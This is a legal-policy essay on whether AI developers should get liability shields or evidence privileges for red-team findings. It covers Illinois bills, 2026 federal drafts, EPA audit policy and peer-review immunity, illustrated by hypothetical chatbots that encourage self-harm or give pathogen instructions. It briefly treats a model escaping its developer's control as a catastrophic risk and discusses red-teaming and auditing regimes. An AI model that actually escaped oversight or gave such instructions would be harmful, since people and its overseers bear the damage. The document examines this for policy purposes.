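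OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 but later disavowed it. It had argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill from April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and would set up an incident reporting system. It would also make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. Munis describes this liability as depending on what the model caused, not on what the developer knew. If the injured user in the chatbot case were a child, his lawyers would need the conversation log and medical evidence more than the red team's report.

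The thresholds in SB 3444 are odd because a developer whose model seriously injured 99 people and did little damage to property would face ordinary liability to all of them, but could owe nothing to anyone if the model injured one more. Supporters can reply, with some truth, that ordinary liability does little to deter disasters too large for the developer to pay for, as the limited-assets version of the earlier numerical example showed. But this is a better argument for compulsory insurance than for immunity, and several leading developers could pay much more than $1 billion.

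### Why a recklessness exception depends on internal warnings

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A plaintiff who has to prove only negligence can use outside research, industry practice or an expert's own tests to argue that the developer should have known about the danger. That evidence doesn't prove that the developer did know. To prove recklessness, the plaintiff has to show that someone at the company knew about the risk and went ahead, and the evidence for that is nearly always inside the company.

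Suppose the red team in the chatbot case had instead found that the chatbot gave usable instructions for making a pathogen in 14 of 200 attempts. The company adds a weak filter and releases the chatbot, and an attacker uses the instructions to kill 150 people. Under SB 3444, the victims' families' whole case would depend on the red team's report and the tester's email, which together give them a strong argument that the company was reckless. In an ordinary negligence suit, they might win without either document.

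Lawyers who criticise the bill think the exception is too narrow. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on its state of mind. She thinks it would be very hard to prove that a developer caused a disaster intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little. But recklessness is easier to prove than intent, and how much easier depends on what testers wrote down and who received it.

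The families need facts that suggest recklessness to survive an early motion to dismiss, but they usually get the company's files only after that stage. A former employee who speaks publicly, or a published safety report that mentions the flaw, could supply those facts. If nobody outside the company knows about the warning, a judge might dismiss the case before the families can request the company's files.

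Immunity earned by publishing can discourage testing. In the earlier numerical example, a developer that has no protection and doesn't test expects to pay $6 million. Now suppose it can get immunity by publishing a safety plan. If it doesn't test, it doesn't know about the flaw, so it is probably not reckless and pays nothing. If it tests, it pays $1 million for the test and has a 20% chance of paying $10 million for a fix, for an average of $3 million, even if no court would call the incomplete fix reckless. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore publish the plan and skip the test.

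Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, which would make skipping a safety test riskier. But it's hard to prove that a company skipped a test because it feared the result, especially if the company can say that the test was expensive or that nobody else ran it.

The incentive improves if the developer gets immunity only by testing and fixing what it finds. Not testing then costs the developer 6 again, while testing and fixing costs 3, so it tests. Injured people would get no compensation, but their expected harm would be only 8, compared with a net loss of 14 if nobody tested. Even full immunity could therefore leave injured people better off as a group, but only if it leads to tests and fixes that would not otherwise happen. If the developer would have tested and fixed the flaw anyway, immunity deprives injured people of the 7.2 they would have expected to recover, given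 the example's 90% chance of liability for a developer with a test record.

None of the immunity bills clearly sets that condition. The RISE Act and SB 3444 both reward publication, which a court can check more easily than the quality of a test or a fix. But a developer can publish a careful plan without learning much about its model.

An evidence shield can also undermine a recklessness exception. If a legislature adopted both, and the shield barred plaintiffs from using safety research to prove what the developer knew, plaintiffs could rarely show that the exception applied. Each measure might look moderate to legislators who considered it separately, but together they would give developers almost complete immunity, even when a company's staff had predicted the disaster in writing.

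Even without a shield, a company could respond to the exception by keeping warnings from senior staff. But a company whose managers take warnings seriously has good reason to document them, because a record of a warning, the response and the reasons for it is also the best defence against a charge of recklessness.

### Federal drafts in 2026

Most of the federal AI proposals of 2026 deal more with testing, audits and the power to stop a release than with private lawsuits. They could still change those lawsuits considerably, because they would create new records of what developers knew, and some would override state law.

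On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four more House members, two from each party, as supporters. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Other House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

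Audits twice a year would give plaintiffs a series of dated findings by outsiders, which they often lack. If an audit in January criticised the chatbot's behaviour in long conversations and the audit in July repeated the criticism, the company could hardly argue that it didn't know. An injured user would care whether he could get the audit reports and show them to a jury, not whether the law protected the auditors from being sued, because he would be suing the developer. The sponsors' announcement does not mention private lawsuits or the use of audit reports in court. If the legislature leaves the question open, the ordinary rules of evidence would apply, and they would usually let the user obtain the reports.

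The sponsors' plans seem to have changed since June. By October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) was using the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, as the standard for judging a rival proposal.

In September, the Republican Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a model that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge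 the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

That proof would resemble the evidence a plaintiff needs for a negligence suit, since it would show which risks the developer knew about and what it did about them. It could also help the developer, because courts usually accept compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence. A developer that had satisfied the commerce secretary would therefore cite this to the jury in its defence.

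The senators had not published the text of their bill by mid-September, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026) expected a difficult negotiation but thought the bill was the most likely route to a federal law that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

The Senate plan would also override state AI laws, which could matter more to injured people than any explicit safe harbour. If a federal statute blocks only state statutes written for AI, an injured user can still sue for negligence. If it blocks all state "requirements" for AI models, a court might decide that these include negligence law. In 2008 the Supreme Court read a similar phrase in the law on medical devices that way, and the decision ended many patients' claims against manufacturers. Such a broad override would in effect give developers immunity without requiring them to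 test, publish or correct anything. A clause preserving injury claims would prevent this.

Some Democrats want to move in the other direction. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released draft legislation in the autumn that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute and dated 9 October, that a federal framework would help only if it overrode the states' differing rules. If suing becomes easier, developers have more to fear from their own records, which strengthens the argument for protecting those records. But developers that didn't test would also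 lose in court more often, which is the remedy that critics of shields prefer.

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a copy. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the leading developers and their models, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. A risk would count as catastrophic if it involved a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threatened at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The department would have to present its evidence to a federal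 judge in Washington to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

TechSpot's account does not mention any immunity or limit on the use of evaluations in lawsuits. The procedure could make some evaluations easier to get, because evidence that the government presents to a judge normally becomes part of the public court record unless the judge seals it. A developer would certainly ask the judge to seal it, partly to protect information that an attacker could use. If the judge allowed the model's release and the model then caused a disaster, the developer would argue that releasing it with a court's approval could not have been reckless.

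Safety advocates criticised the draft for other reasons. Hashim argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had said by 20 October that it would revise the bill.

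## Conditions: good faith, correction and disclosure

Under the Illinois bill, a developer could earn immunity by publishing a safety plan, even if it never fixed a flaw. The usual stricter conditions are that the developer tested in good faith, corrected what it found and disclosed it in time. These should keep a company from staging a test to hide what it already knows, or from finding a danger and leaving it in place. Most models for these conditions come from medicine and pollution control, where compliance is easier to check.

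### Good faith when the developer is the researcher

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, part of the framework it launched in January 2026, defines good-faith research as testing for, investigating or correcting a possible flaw in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. The researcher must also use the findings "primarily" to make the system or its users safer. Research may fail the definition if the researcher withholds findings until someone pays, takes sensitive data or copies the system to build a competitor.

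Companies fear these things from outsiders. A developer has no reason to demand money for its own findings or copy its own model. Its red team will usually meet the condition on avoiding harm because it works with simulated users, although a developer that quietly weakened a filter for some real users to see what happened would not. The remaining conditions concern the purpose of the research and the use of its results, and a company's motives for both are mixed. The red team in the chatbot case tested partly to protect users and partly to help the head of product decide when to ship, and a court would struggle to say which purpose came first.

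A developer could also meet the whole definition and then do nothing about what it found. HackerOne lists correction as one possible purpose of the research, not as a duty, which makes sense for outsiders because they can't fix someone else's model. If a legislature applied the same words to developers, the chatbot company's report would qualify because its testers were honest, even though the company later released the chatbot with only a partial filter.

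A test of motive is also hard to apply because the best evidence of a company's motives is in the internal messages that an evidence shield would withhold. HackerOne's older statement on security research avoids some of this difficulty by referring disagreements about good faith to common best practices, which shifts the test from the researcher's motives to their conduct.

Congress took the same approach in 1986 to protect peer review in hospitals. Doctors who discipline a colleague risk being sued by that colleague, so Congress gave them conditional immunity from damages. According to *Bryan v. James E. Holmes Regional Medical Ctr* (1994), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, a House committee first considered a good-faith standard but dropped it for fear that courts would look only at the reviewers' state of mind. To qualify for immunity, reviewers must instead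 make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give the doctor a fair procedure, and reasonably believe that the facts justify their action and that it will further good care.

In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008), a Dallas cardiologist argued that his hospital had restricted his work because he was a threat to competing doctors. He won a judgment of about $33 million, but the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed it. The court held that the reviewers' good or bad faith was irrelevant, and that their conclusions didn't have to be correct as long as they were reasonable given the information available at the time.

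A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that ran a competent test, sent the results to someone with the power to delay the release and responded reasonably to what it found, even if its only aim was to look good in court. Users would lose little, since a good test followed by a good fix prevents the same injuries whatever the motive. LSU Law Center's *Good Faith or Objective Standard?* points out that an objective standard also makes it much easier for reviewers to know they will be protected. Honest reviewers can still lose their immunity if their procedure is bad enough.

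Such a standard is predictable only to the extent that experts agree about good practice. According to *The Tenth Circuit Lowers the Evidentiary Burden to Overcome Peer Review Immunity*, the court held in *Brown v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services* that a doctor need only show that medical experts disagree about whether the scope of a review was reasonable. Experts on AI testing disagree about far more than scope, so under the same rule almost any plaintiff who could afford an expert could challenge a developer's protection.

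Peer review also differs from red-teaming in whom the legal protection disadvantages. A disciplined doctor gets notice and usually a hearing, but the people whom a chatbot later injures have no part in the red team's work. A legislature that copied the peer-review rule would therefore need to protect them in some other way. The obvious option is to require developers to correct the problems they find.

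### When an AI flaw counts as corrected

A factory that discharges too much of a chemical into a river has usually exceeded a limit in its permit, and it corrects the violation by bringing the discharge below that limit. No law sets a rate at which a chatbot may encourage self-harm, and engineers can seldom reduce the rate to zero. A model learns its behaviour from training, so there is usually no faulty line of code to delete, but engineers can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter. These measures make the failure rarer in the kinds of conversation the engineers thought to test, but users will have other kinds.

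A fix may not last, either. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that AI systems change constantly as developers adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their behaviour. An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations on a sensitive subject, and the developer retrains it to bring the rate down to 0.5%. Over ten million such conversations, there would be 50,000 failures instead of 500,000. Whether the developer has corrected the flaw depends on the standard used for correction.

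If the law demands a full cure, a developer that has only partly fixed a flaw has not corrected it. This standard is clear, but a developer that expects never to meet it has no reason to try. It also gives developers a reason to define the flaw narrowly. A company could define the flaw as the chatbot's response to 14 particular prompts, train the model to handle those 14 and claim a complete cure.

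If the law demands reasonable steps, the developer has probably done enough. Oregon takes roughly this approach in *Environmental audit privilege*, a section of the Oregon Revised Statutes. Companies can withhold voluntary audits in civil cases, but if an audit shows a violation, the company keeps the privilege only if it "promptly initiated" appropriate efforts to comply and pursued them with reasonable diligence. But if another month of work could have cut the chatbot's failure rate to 0.05%, preventing 45,000 of the remaining failures, a judge might think the developer stopped too soon. Whether the developer did enough is close to the question at the centre of a negligence suit, so the judge would have to decide much of the case before deciding what evidence the jury could see.

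Requiring a measured reduction would be harder on developers whose models were safer to begin with, although it looks more objective. If the statute required a 90% cut, this developer would just qualify, but a more careful developer whose model failed 0.5% of the time from the start would have to reach 0.05% to get the same protection. A developer could also make its first test unusually harsh so that the later improvement looked larger. Nor would a percentage cut limit the total number of failures. If the chatbot became ten times as popular, there would be 500,000 failures again.

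The average can also hide who is at risk. Suppose 1% of the ten million conversations last for hours, and all the remaining failures happen in those. The chatbot would then fail in half of its long conversations, which may be the kind people in distress are most likely to have.

Small tests can't establish rates this low. If the true rate were 0.5%, a red team that ran 200 conversations would see no failures more than a third of the time. Finding no failures in 200 conversations is also statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 1.5%, or nearly 150,000 failures in ten million conversations. A statute that relied on measurement would therefore have to specify the size of the test and probably require someone other than the developer to choose the conversations.

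The strictest standard would require the developer to withdraw the product. That would prevent all 50,000 failures, but also the 9,950,000 conversations that go well, and some users would move to a chatbot that fails more often. This is too much to demand for most flaws. But if each failure gave someone usable instructions for making a pathogen, 50,000 would be intolerable, and the developer should at least withdraw the feature until it had a much better fix.

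The standard should therefore depend on how bad the failure is. A legislature could set a maximum failure rate for each level of harm and require any further fix that is clearly worth its cost. Protection could apply only to the model version that the developer retested. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

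### The conditions of the environmental audit policy

Kolt and colleagues looked to environmental regulation, among other fields, for a model. The best-known safe harbour in that field is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) audit policy, which dates from 1995. Under the revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays no punitive penalty for a violation it reports, though EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. EPA will also generally not recommend prosecuting the company.

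| Condition | What the company must do | What the condition prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | Find the violation through an audit or a compliance system | Full credit for a lucky discovery |
| Voluntary discovery | Find it through checks that no law required | Credit for obeying the law |
| Prompt disclosure | Tell EPA in writing within 21 days | Sitting on bad news |
| Independent discovery | Disclose before an agency, plaintiff or whistleblower exposes the violation | Confessing only when caught |
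| Correction | Correct the violation, usually within 60 days, certify this in writing and remedy any harm | Confessing and carrying on |
| Prevention | Agree in writing to take steps against a recurrence | Treating only the symptom |
| No repeats | Have no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across sites in the past five | Using the policy as a licence |
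| No excluded violations | Have caused no serious harm or possible imminent danger, and broken no specific order | Leniency in the worst cases |
| Cooperation | Give EPA the information it needs and hide nothing | A selective confession |

EPA's policy is a weak precedent for an evidence shield. It reduces what a company owes the government but does not protect it from claims by neighbours harmed by its pollution. EPA also firmly opposes state laws that make environmental audits privileged, partly because they withhold evidence from people who have been harmed. But the policy's conditions are more detailed than those in any of the AI proposals, so they are worth applying to a chatbot.

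The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. In the chatbot case, the period would start when a tester saw the pattern of failures, perhaps weeks before the head of product read the report. This stops managers from gaining time by staying uninformed. But AI developers would find the rule hard to follow, because a busy red team finds failures every day. EPA recommends that companies disclose when in doubt, but a regulator that received every doubtful chatbot response would soon stop reading them. An AI rule would need a threshold, such as a failure rate or a level of harm.

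Even a clear deadline can be too short. EPA originally gave companies 10 days after discovering a violation to disclose it. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures were late, and about half of those met every other condition. Most of the late disclosures arrived 10 to 20 days after discovery, so EPA extended the period to 21 days.

The condition on independent discovery gives employees some power, because a company loses the benefit if a whistleblower reaches the government first. The tester who emailed about the filter could, in effect, set the company a deadline. This gives managers a good reason to take warnings seriously, but a worse manager might intimidate the tester instead. The condition therefore works well only alongside strong protection for whistleblowers.

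The rule on repeat violations depends on what counts as a site, which has no obvious equivalent in AI. If each new model counted as a new site, a developer could release the same flaw every six months and get protection each time. If the rule covered all of a developer's models and any similar flaw, nearly every developer would soon be a repeat offender, since users keep finding new ways around the same safeguards. The fairest version might count a violation as a repeat only if the developer reintroduced a flaw that it had certified as corrected.

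The exclusion for serious harm is the hardest to transfer. Many environmental violations hurt nobody, so EPA can exclude the harmful ones and still forgive many others. As of 2000, it had never denied a company credit on this ground. But an injury suit exists only because someone claims to have been hurt, so a shield that excluded serious harm would not apply in the suits developers fear most. A legislature could instead withdraw the shield for injuries that occur after the correction deadline, or for disasters above a certain size. SB 3444, however, protects developers only when the harm is enormous.

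### Something for nothing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes a safe harbour that would protect auditors and good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. An auditor usually has much less money than the developer it examines, and might refuse to work on the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. For example, a developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. To be protected, auditors and researchers would have to work under disclosed rules, disclose flaws responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. They would not get blanket immunity, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had met these conditions.

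The main risk the paper identifies in its own proposal is a "liability gap", in which an injured person can recover from neither the auditor nor the developer. This could happen to an injured chatbot user if the law protected the auditor and also protected the chatbot company for having hired one.

Brundage and his co-authors discuss shields for developers only in a footnote, and take no position on whether they are a good idea. They think the case for shields is strongest when users knowingly misuse a system in a way that even best practices could not have prevented. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors, which they say would leave almost everyone worse off. By this reasoning, the company in the chatbot case has a poor claim to a shield, because its user was in distress and was not misusing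 anything. A developer with excellent safeguards would have a better claim if a skilled attacker got around them.

### Who has to prove what

Most people who favour a shield would deny it to a reckless developer. Similarly, EPA may still recommend criminal prosecution if senior managers were consciously involved in violations or wilfully blind to them. But as with the immunity bills, a recklessness exception does little for an injured user if a shield hides the internal warnings that would prove recklessness.

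Under the Oregon statute, a judge reads the documents in private and must order a company to disclose an audit if it claimed the privilege for a fraudulent purpose, if the privilege doesn't cover the material, or if the company was slow to correct a violation. The judge can release only the parts that matter to the dispute. *Waiver of privilege*, a section of the Oregon Revised Statutes on health-care organisations, gives as an example of fraud an audit run to conceal a violation. A similar rule for AI would require disclosure from a company that received complaints about its chatbot and then set up a "red team" to discuss them in secret.

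Private review works well when a judge can recognise the problem by reading. Anyone can understand an email warning that a filter misses long conversations. A judge will find it much harder to tell whether retraining cut a failure rate to 0.5%, especially if only the company's engineers can explain the figures. Oregon partly solves this in criminal cases by letting prosecutors read a sealed audit to prepare for the private hearing, though they may not use it for anything else unless the judge releases it. A court could give the user's lawyer and expert the same limited access.

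The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be after a partial fix. Oregon's environmental statute requires the company to prove that it acted promptly and diligently, while the person seeking the audit has to prove only a claim of fraud. Oregon's *Petition for in camera hearing on privilege of compliance self-evaluative audit document* (2019), which covers organisations that coordinate health care, requires the organisation to show only that the privilege applies. The other side must then prove an exception. Peer-review immunity is more generous still, because courts presume that reviewers met the standards until the disciplined doctor shows that they probably didn't.

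The first arrangement is the fairest for AI research because the developer has the test results, the model and the engineers. An injured user can hardly prove that a fix was inadequate when the shield prevents them from seeing how well it worked.

A developer should also lose the shield when it relies on its research in court, as a lender does under the privilege for self-tests. Otherwise the chatbot company could tell jurors that 186 of its 200 conversations went well and withhold the analysis of the other 14. It is difficult to decide how much else the developer must then disclose. A developer that had to produce only the test it cited could run ten tests and cite the best, but one that had to produce every safety document might never mention its research. A reasonable middle position would cover all tests of the same danger in the same model, including later tests of the fix.

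This rule hurts careful developers the most, since they have the best results to show. A company that found a flaw and nearly eliminated it would have to choose between keeping the research secret and using it to prove that it took reasonable care. Many would choose to disclose, and the privilege would give them little more than the right to make that choice. Oregon lets a company show an audit to a buyer or lender without losing the privilege. AI developers would probably ask for the same right when they raise money from investors.

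### The cost of uncertain protection

Each condition makes the shield harder to abuse, but also gives an honest developer another way to lose it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which extended lawyer-client privilege to conversations with ordinary employees, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". The government had argued that companies would consult lawyers even without the privilege, to avoid liability. The Court replied that the depth and quality of their investigations would still suffer. Supporters of a shield could give the same answer to people who say that AI developers will test anyway.

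Conditions that each look easy to meet can together remove a developer's incentive to test. In the earlier numerical example, a shield made testing worthwhile by reducing the chance of liability after a fix from 90% to 30%. If the developer isn't sure that the shield will hold, it will test only if it thinks the chance of the shield holding is better than 87.5%. If the shield depends on nine independent conditions and the developer has a 98% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all nine is only about 83%, so it doesn't test.

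The calculation is too pessimistic about some of the conditions, because a developer can control whether it meets a deadline or preserves its records. Strict rules like these create little uncertainty if they are clear. Most of the uncertainty comes from conditions that a judge will assess years later, such as whether a fix was good enough. EPA's policy is also uncertain because it is only guidance, which the agency can depart from or revise without notice. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes the current EPA as favouring cooperation over adversarial enforcement, but a company can't count on the next administration to agree. Even so, about 670 organisations had used the policy by October 1999, so some companies will evidently accept uncertain protection.

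A legislature could also offer partial protection to developers that miss a condition. EPA forgives 75% of the punitive penalty if a company meets every condition except systematic discovery. If missing one condition raised the AI developer's chance of liability to 50% instead of 90%, the developer would test as long as it thought it had more than a 62.5% chance of full protection. Partial protection makes sense for a developer that reports late, but not for one that never fixes the flaw.

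Another option is to protect less and attach fewer conditions. The Supreme Court could make the privilege in *Upjohn* fairly certain because it covered only what employees told the lawyers. The tax authorities could still ask the same employees what had happened, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Similarly, a shield could cover only a red team's written opinions and leave its test data and the decision to release open to discovery. This narrower shield would do less damage when an undeserving company received it.

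The peer-review law combines a flexible standard with a checklist. A hospital that follows the checklist automatically meets the standard of fair procedure for the disciplined doctor, but one that misses an item can still argue that its procedure was fair. An AI statute could treat correction the same way. For example, it could guarantee protection to a developer that retests a fix on several thousand new conversations, stays below a set failure rate and reports the result within 21 days. Someone would have to update the checklist as models changed. If it became outdated, developers could satisfy it with tests that no longer found the important flaws, and would again get protection without giving anything in return.

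## What injured people would lose, and the case for requiring tests instead

Even a shield with sensible conditions takes evidence away from some people with good claims. The injured user in the chatbot case could lose because jurors never saw the red team's report, even though the company knew before release that its filter missed long conversations. Supporters of shields reply that he can prove his case in other ways, or that a judge can make an exception for him. How well either works depends mostly on whether he has to prove what the company knew. Critics would rather require developers to run the tests and let injured people see the results.

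### Proof that exists only inside the company

An outsider can often show that a product is dangerous, but can seldom show what its maker knew without the maker's files. Losing those files hurts a plaintiff well before trial. *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc* (Imwinkelried and McCall, 1999) estimates that roughly 95% of civil cases end without a trial. Most plaintiffs therefore settle for an amount that depends on their evidence, and some cannot find a lawyer.

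Suppose the user's losses are $1 million and punitive damages would add $2 million. With the report, he has a 70% chance of compensation and a 30% chance of punitive damages, so his claim is worth $1.3 million on average. A lawyer who takes a third of the award expects about $433,000 from a case that costs $150,000 to bring. Without the report, the chances fall to 40% and 5%, and the claim is worth $500,000. The lawyer's share falls to about $167,000, while the cost of the case rises to $250,000 because it needs new tests. No lawyer who works for a share of the award would take the case, so the user gets nothing, despite a 40% chance of compensation if it had been brought.

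The usual defence of a shield is that it leaves the underlying facts open to both sides, but this defence is weaker for AI than for pollution. FindLaw describes a case in which the court protected a company's evaluation of itself but held that the facts beneath it were not privileged. If an audit finds solvent in the groundwater, a neighbour can still take a sample. If a chatbot fails in 7% of long conversations, that is also a fact, but finding it requires running many conversations and counting the failures. The user's chat log proves only one failure, which the company can dismiss as a one-off.

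The answer is weakest when the user has to prove what the company knew. Even if the shield lets the user's lawyers question the head of product, three years later he or she may honestly remember the report as less alarming than its text would show.

### Repeating the tests on a preserved model

Unlike the makers of most products, an AI developer can keep an exact copy of the version that injured a user. A court could order the company to let the user's expert run new conversations on that copy. If the expert found a failure rate similar to the one in the company's own report, the jury would have good evidence of the flaw from someone the company didn't employ, and the report would matter less.

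Besides the model, the copy has to include the chatbot's hidden instructions, the filter, the settings that control how randomly it answers, and whatever it had stored about the user, because these also affect its behaviour. A company might keep the model for years but overwrite the filter every week. US companies generally have to preserve evidence only once they expect a lawsuit, and the company may have retired the whole system before the user found a lawyer. A legislature could make preservation a condition of the shield, so that a developer that couldn't produce a working copy would have to hand over its report.

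Even with a preserved model, the expert doesn't know where to look. The red team may have spent weeks learning which conversations went wrong. If the chatbot seldom fails in the conversations an outsider would think to try, an expert who ran 200 of them could easily find no failures, and the company would show that result to the jury. The expert needs the red team's prompts, so a rule that only made the report inadmissible would be much fairer here than a privilege.

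Even a successful retest can't show that the company knew, so it would not be enough to win punitive damages or defeat an immunity like the one in Illinois SB 3444.

### Ordinary records presented as research

In January 1954, US cigarette makers published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which promised to pay for research into tobacco and health. For years, they told the public that they would disclose what they found. More than 40 years later, Minnesota and a health insurer sued them for the cost of treating smokers and asked for the research. The companies claimed that much of it was privileged because it involved their lawyers.

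The court had appointed Mark Gehan to examine these claims, and he rejected many of them. He found that the companies had set up a committee of lawyers and passed research through it to create the false impression that all of it was legal work. They had planned to publish results that made smoking look safe and to suppress the others. His grounds for disclosure were that the companies had not done the research mainly for a legal purpose and that the scheme was, in a broad sense, a fraud. The court adopted his report in March 1998.

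A privilege for safety research would have removed the first ground, because the companies would not have needed to disguise their research as legal advice to protect it. Their conduct is the best historical evidence for the relabelling objection, since it shows an industry reorganising its research around whatever protection the law offered.

Law professors Imwinkelried and McCall nevertheless favour a privilege for self-critical analysis. They agree that the tobacco companies should have had to disclose the research, but they worry that applying the ordinary rules for lawyers' communications to long-term safety research would discourage such research. Under their approach, the companies might have qualified for the privilege at first but would have lost it by publishing a misleading selection of their results.

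That exception would apply to a developer that advertises its good test scores and hides the bad ones, but not to one that says nothing about its scores. A plaintiff may also struggle to show that the published results are misleading without seeing the ones the company left out, so a judge would have to compare the two sets in private.

Relabelling can also happen in good faith. The chatbot company could call its release meetings safety reviews, invite a tester to each one, and believe that this was good practice. Robbins predicts that a privilege for conversations with AI systems would split lawsuits into preliminary fights over which records qualify. The same would probably happen with safety research, and a large developer can afford those fights more easily than an injured user can.

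### Dangers that stay secret

The user at least knows he was injured. Other people are still using the chatbot, and a shield may keep them from learning what the red team found. Lawsuits are one way the public hears about dangers a company has studied privately, as the disclosures about Meta showed.

Environmental groups and journalists made this argument about state laws that protect companies' pollution audits. According to PBS's *Trade Secrets*, at least 25 state legislatures had adopted such laws, which let companies keep toxic releases and workers' exposure secret if they discovered the problems themselves. Laws like Oregon's are narrower than that description, because a company loses the privilege if it doesn't promptly correct a violation. But the company can still fix a leak without telling the people who drank the water before the repair.

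Some laws also made it riskier to speak out. Bedford warned in *Dirty Secrets*, a campaign report against the audit laws, that bills modelled on Colorado's would punish workers and neighbours with a $10,000 fine and a year in jail for revealing privileged information, even if they hadn't known it was privileged. A similar penalty in an AI statute could silence the tester who emailed about the filter, or a journalist who received a copy of the email.

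A legal shield could also hinder state investigations. An EPA official told Multinational Monitor (1998), a magazine about corporate conduct, that a polluter might escape prosecution for illegal dumping if the informant who reported it had learned of it from an audit, because the audit would have tainted the evidence. An attorney general who opened a case against the chatbot company after a call from the tester could face the same challenge. A shield for AI research therefore needs a clause that lets the state use evidence it obtains from other sources, even if the tip came from a protected document.

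Supporters can point out that a judge may release protected documents to someone who shows a strong enough need, as the court in *Bredice* allowed. This could save the user's claim if the company had retired the chatbot and no other proof was left. However, he would have to explain why he needed a report he had never read. Releasing the documents also does little for anyone else, because a judge weighs the needs of the people in the case and will often order them to keep the documents confidential.

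A duty to warn would protect other users better. The company could keep the report confidential but would have to tell users, within a few weeks, that the chatbot can encourage self-harm in long conversations. Users need that warning more than they need the red team's analysis. But a company breaks the duty only if it knew of the danger and kept quiet, and the report would prove that it knew. A regulator could therefore enforce the duty only if it could read the report and use it against the company.

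The secrecy objection is strongest when applied to large developers, because they already test their models. If a company would run a test only with a shield, the shield hides nothing that users would otherwise have learned.

### Strict liability in exchange for a shield

A legislature could make up for the lost evidence by adopting strict liability, so that injured people would no longer have to prove carelessness or knowledge.

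Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability for the most advanced AI, like the rule for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He thinks a developer that had done all the standard testing would probably escape a negligence claim over a misused model, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. His argument suggests why victims might accept a shield as part of a bargain, though he doesn't propose one. If negligence law often fails them even when the company knew of the danger, they could do better by giving up evidence of what it knew in exchange for strict liability.

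The table applies this bargain to the user's claim, with the same invented losses of $1 million and possible punitive damages of $2 million.

| Rule | Chance of compensation | Chance of punitive damages | Average value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no shield | 70% | 30% | $1.3 million |
| Negligence with a shield | 40% | 5% | $0.5 million |
| Strict liability with a shield | 80% | 5% | $0.9 million |
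| Strict liability, no shield | 80% | 30% | $1.4 million |

With the bargain, the user is more likely to be compensated than under negligence without a shield. He can also find a lawyer again, because a third of $900,000 is more than the $250,000 the case costs. But his claim is worth less on average because he has almost no chance of punitive damages. A user who mainly needs to pay medical bills might prefer the bargain anyway, but one whose child had died and who wanted a jury to condemn what the company did probably wouldn't.

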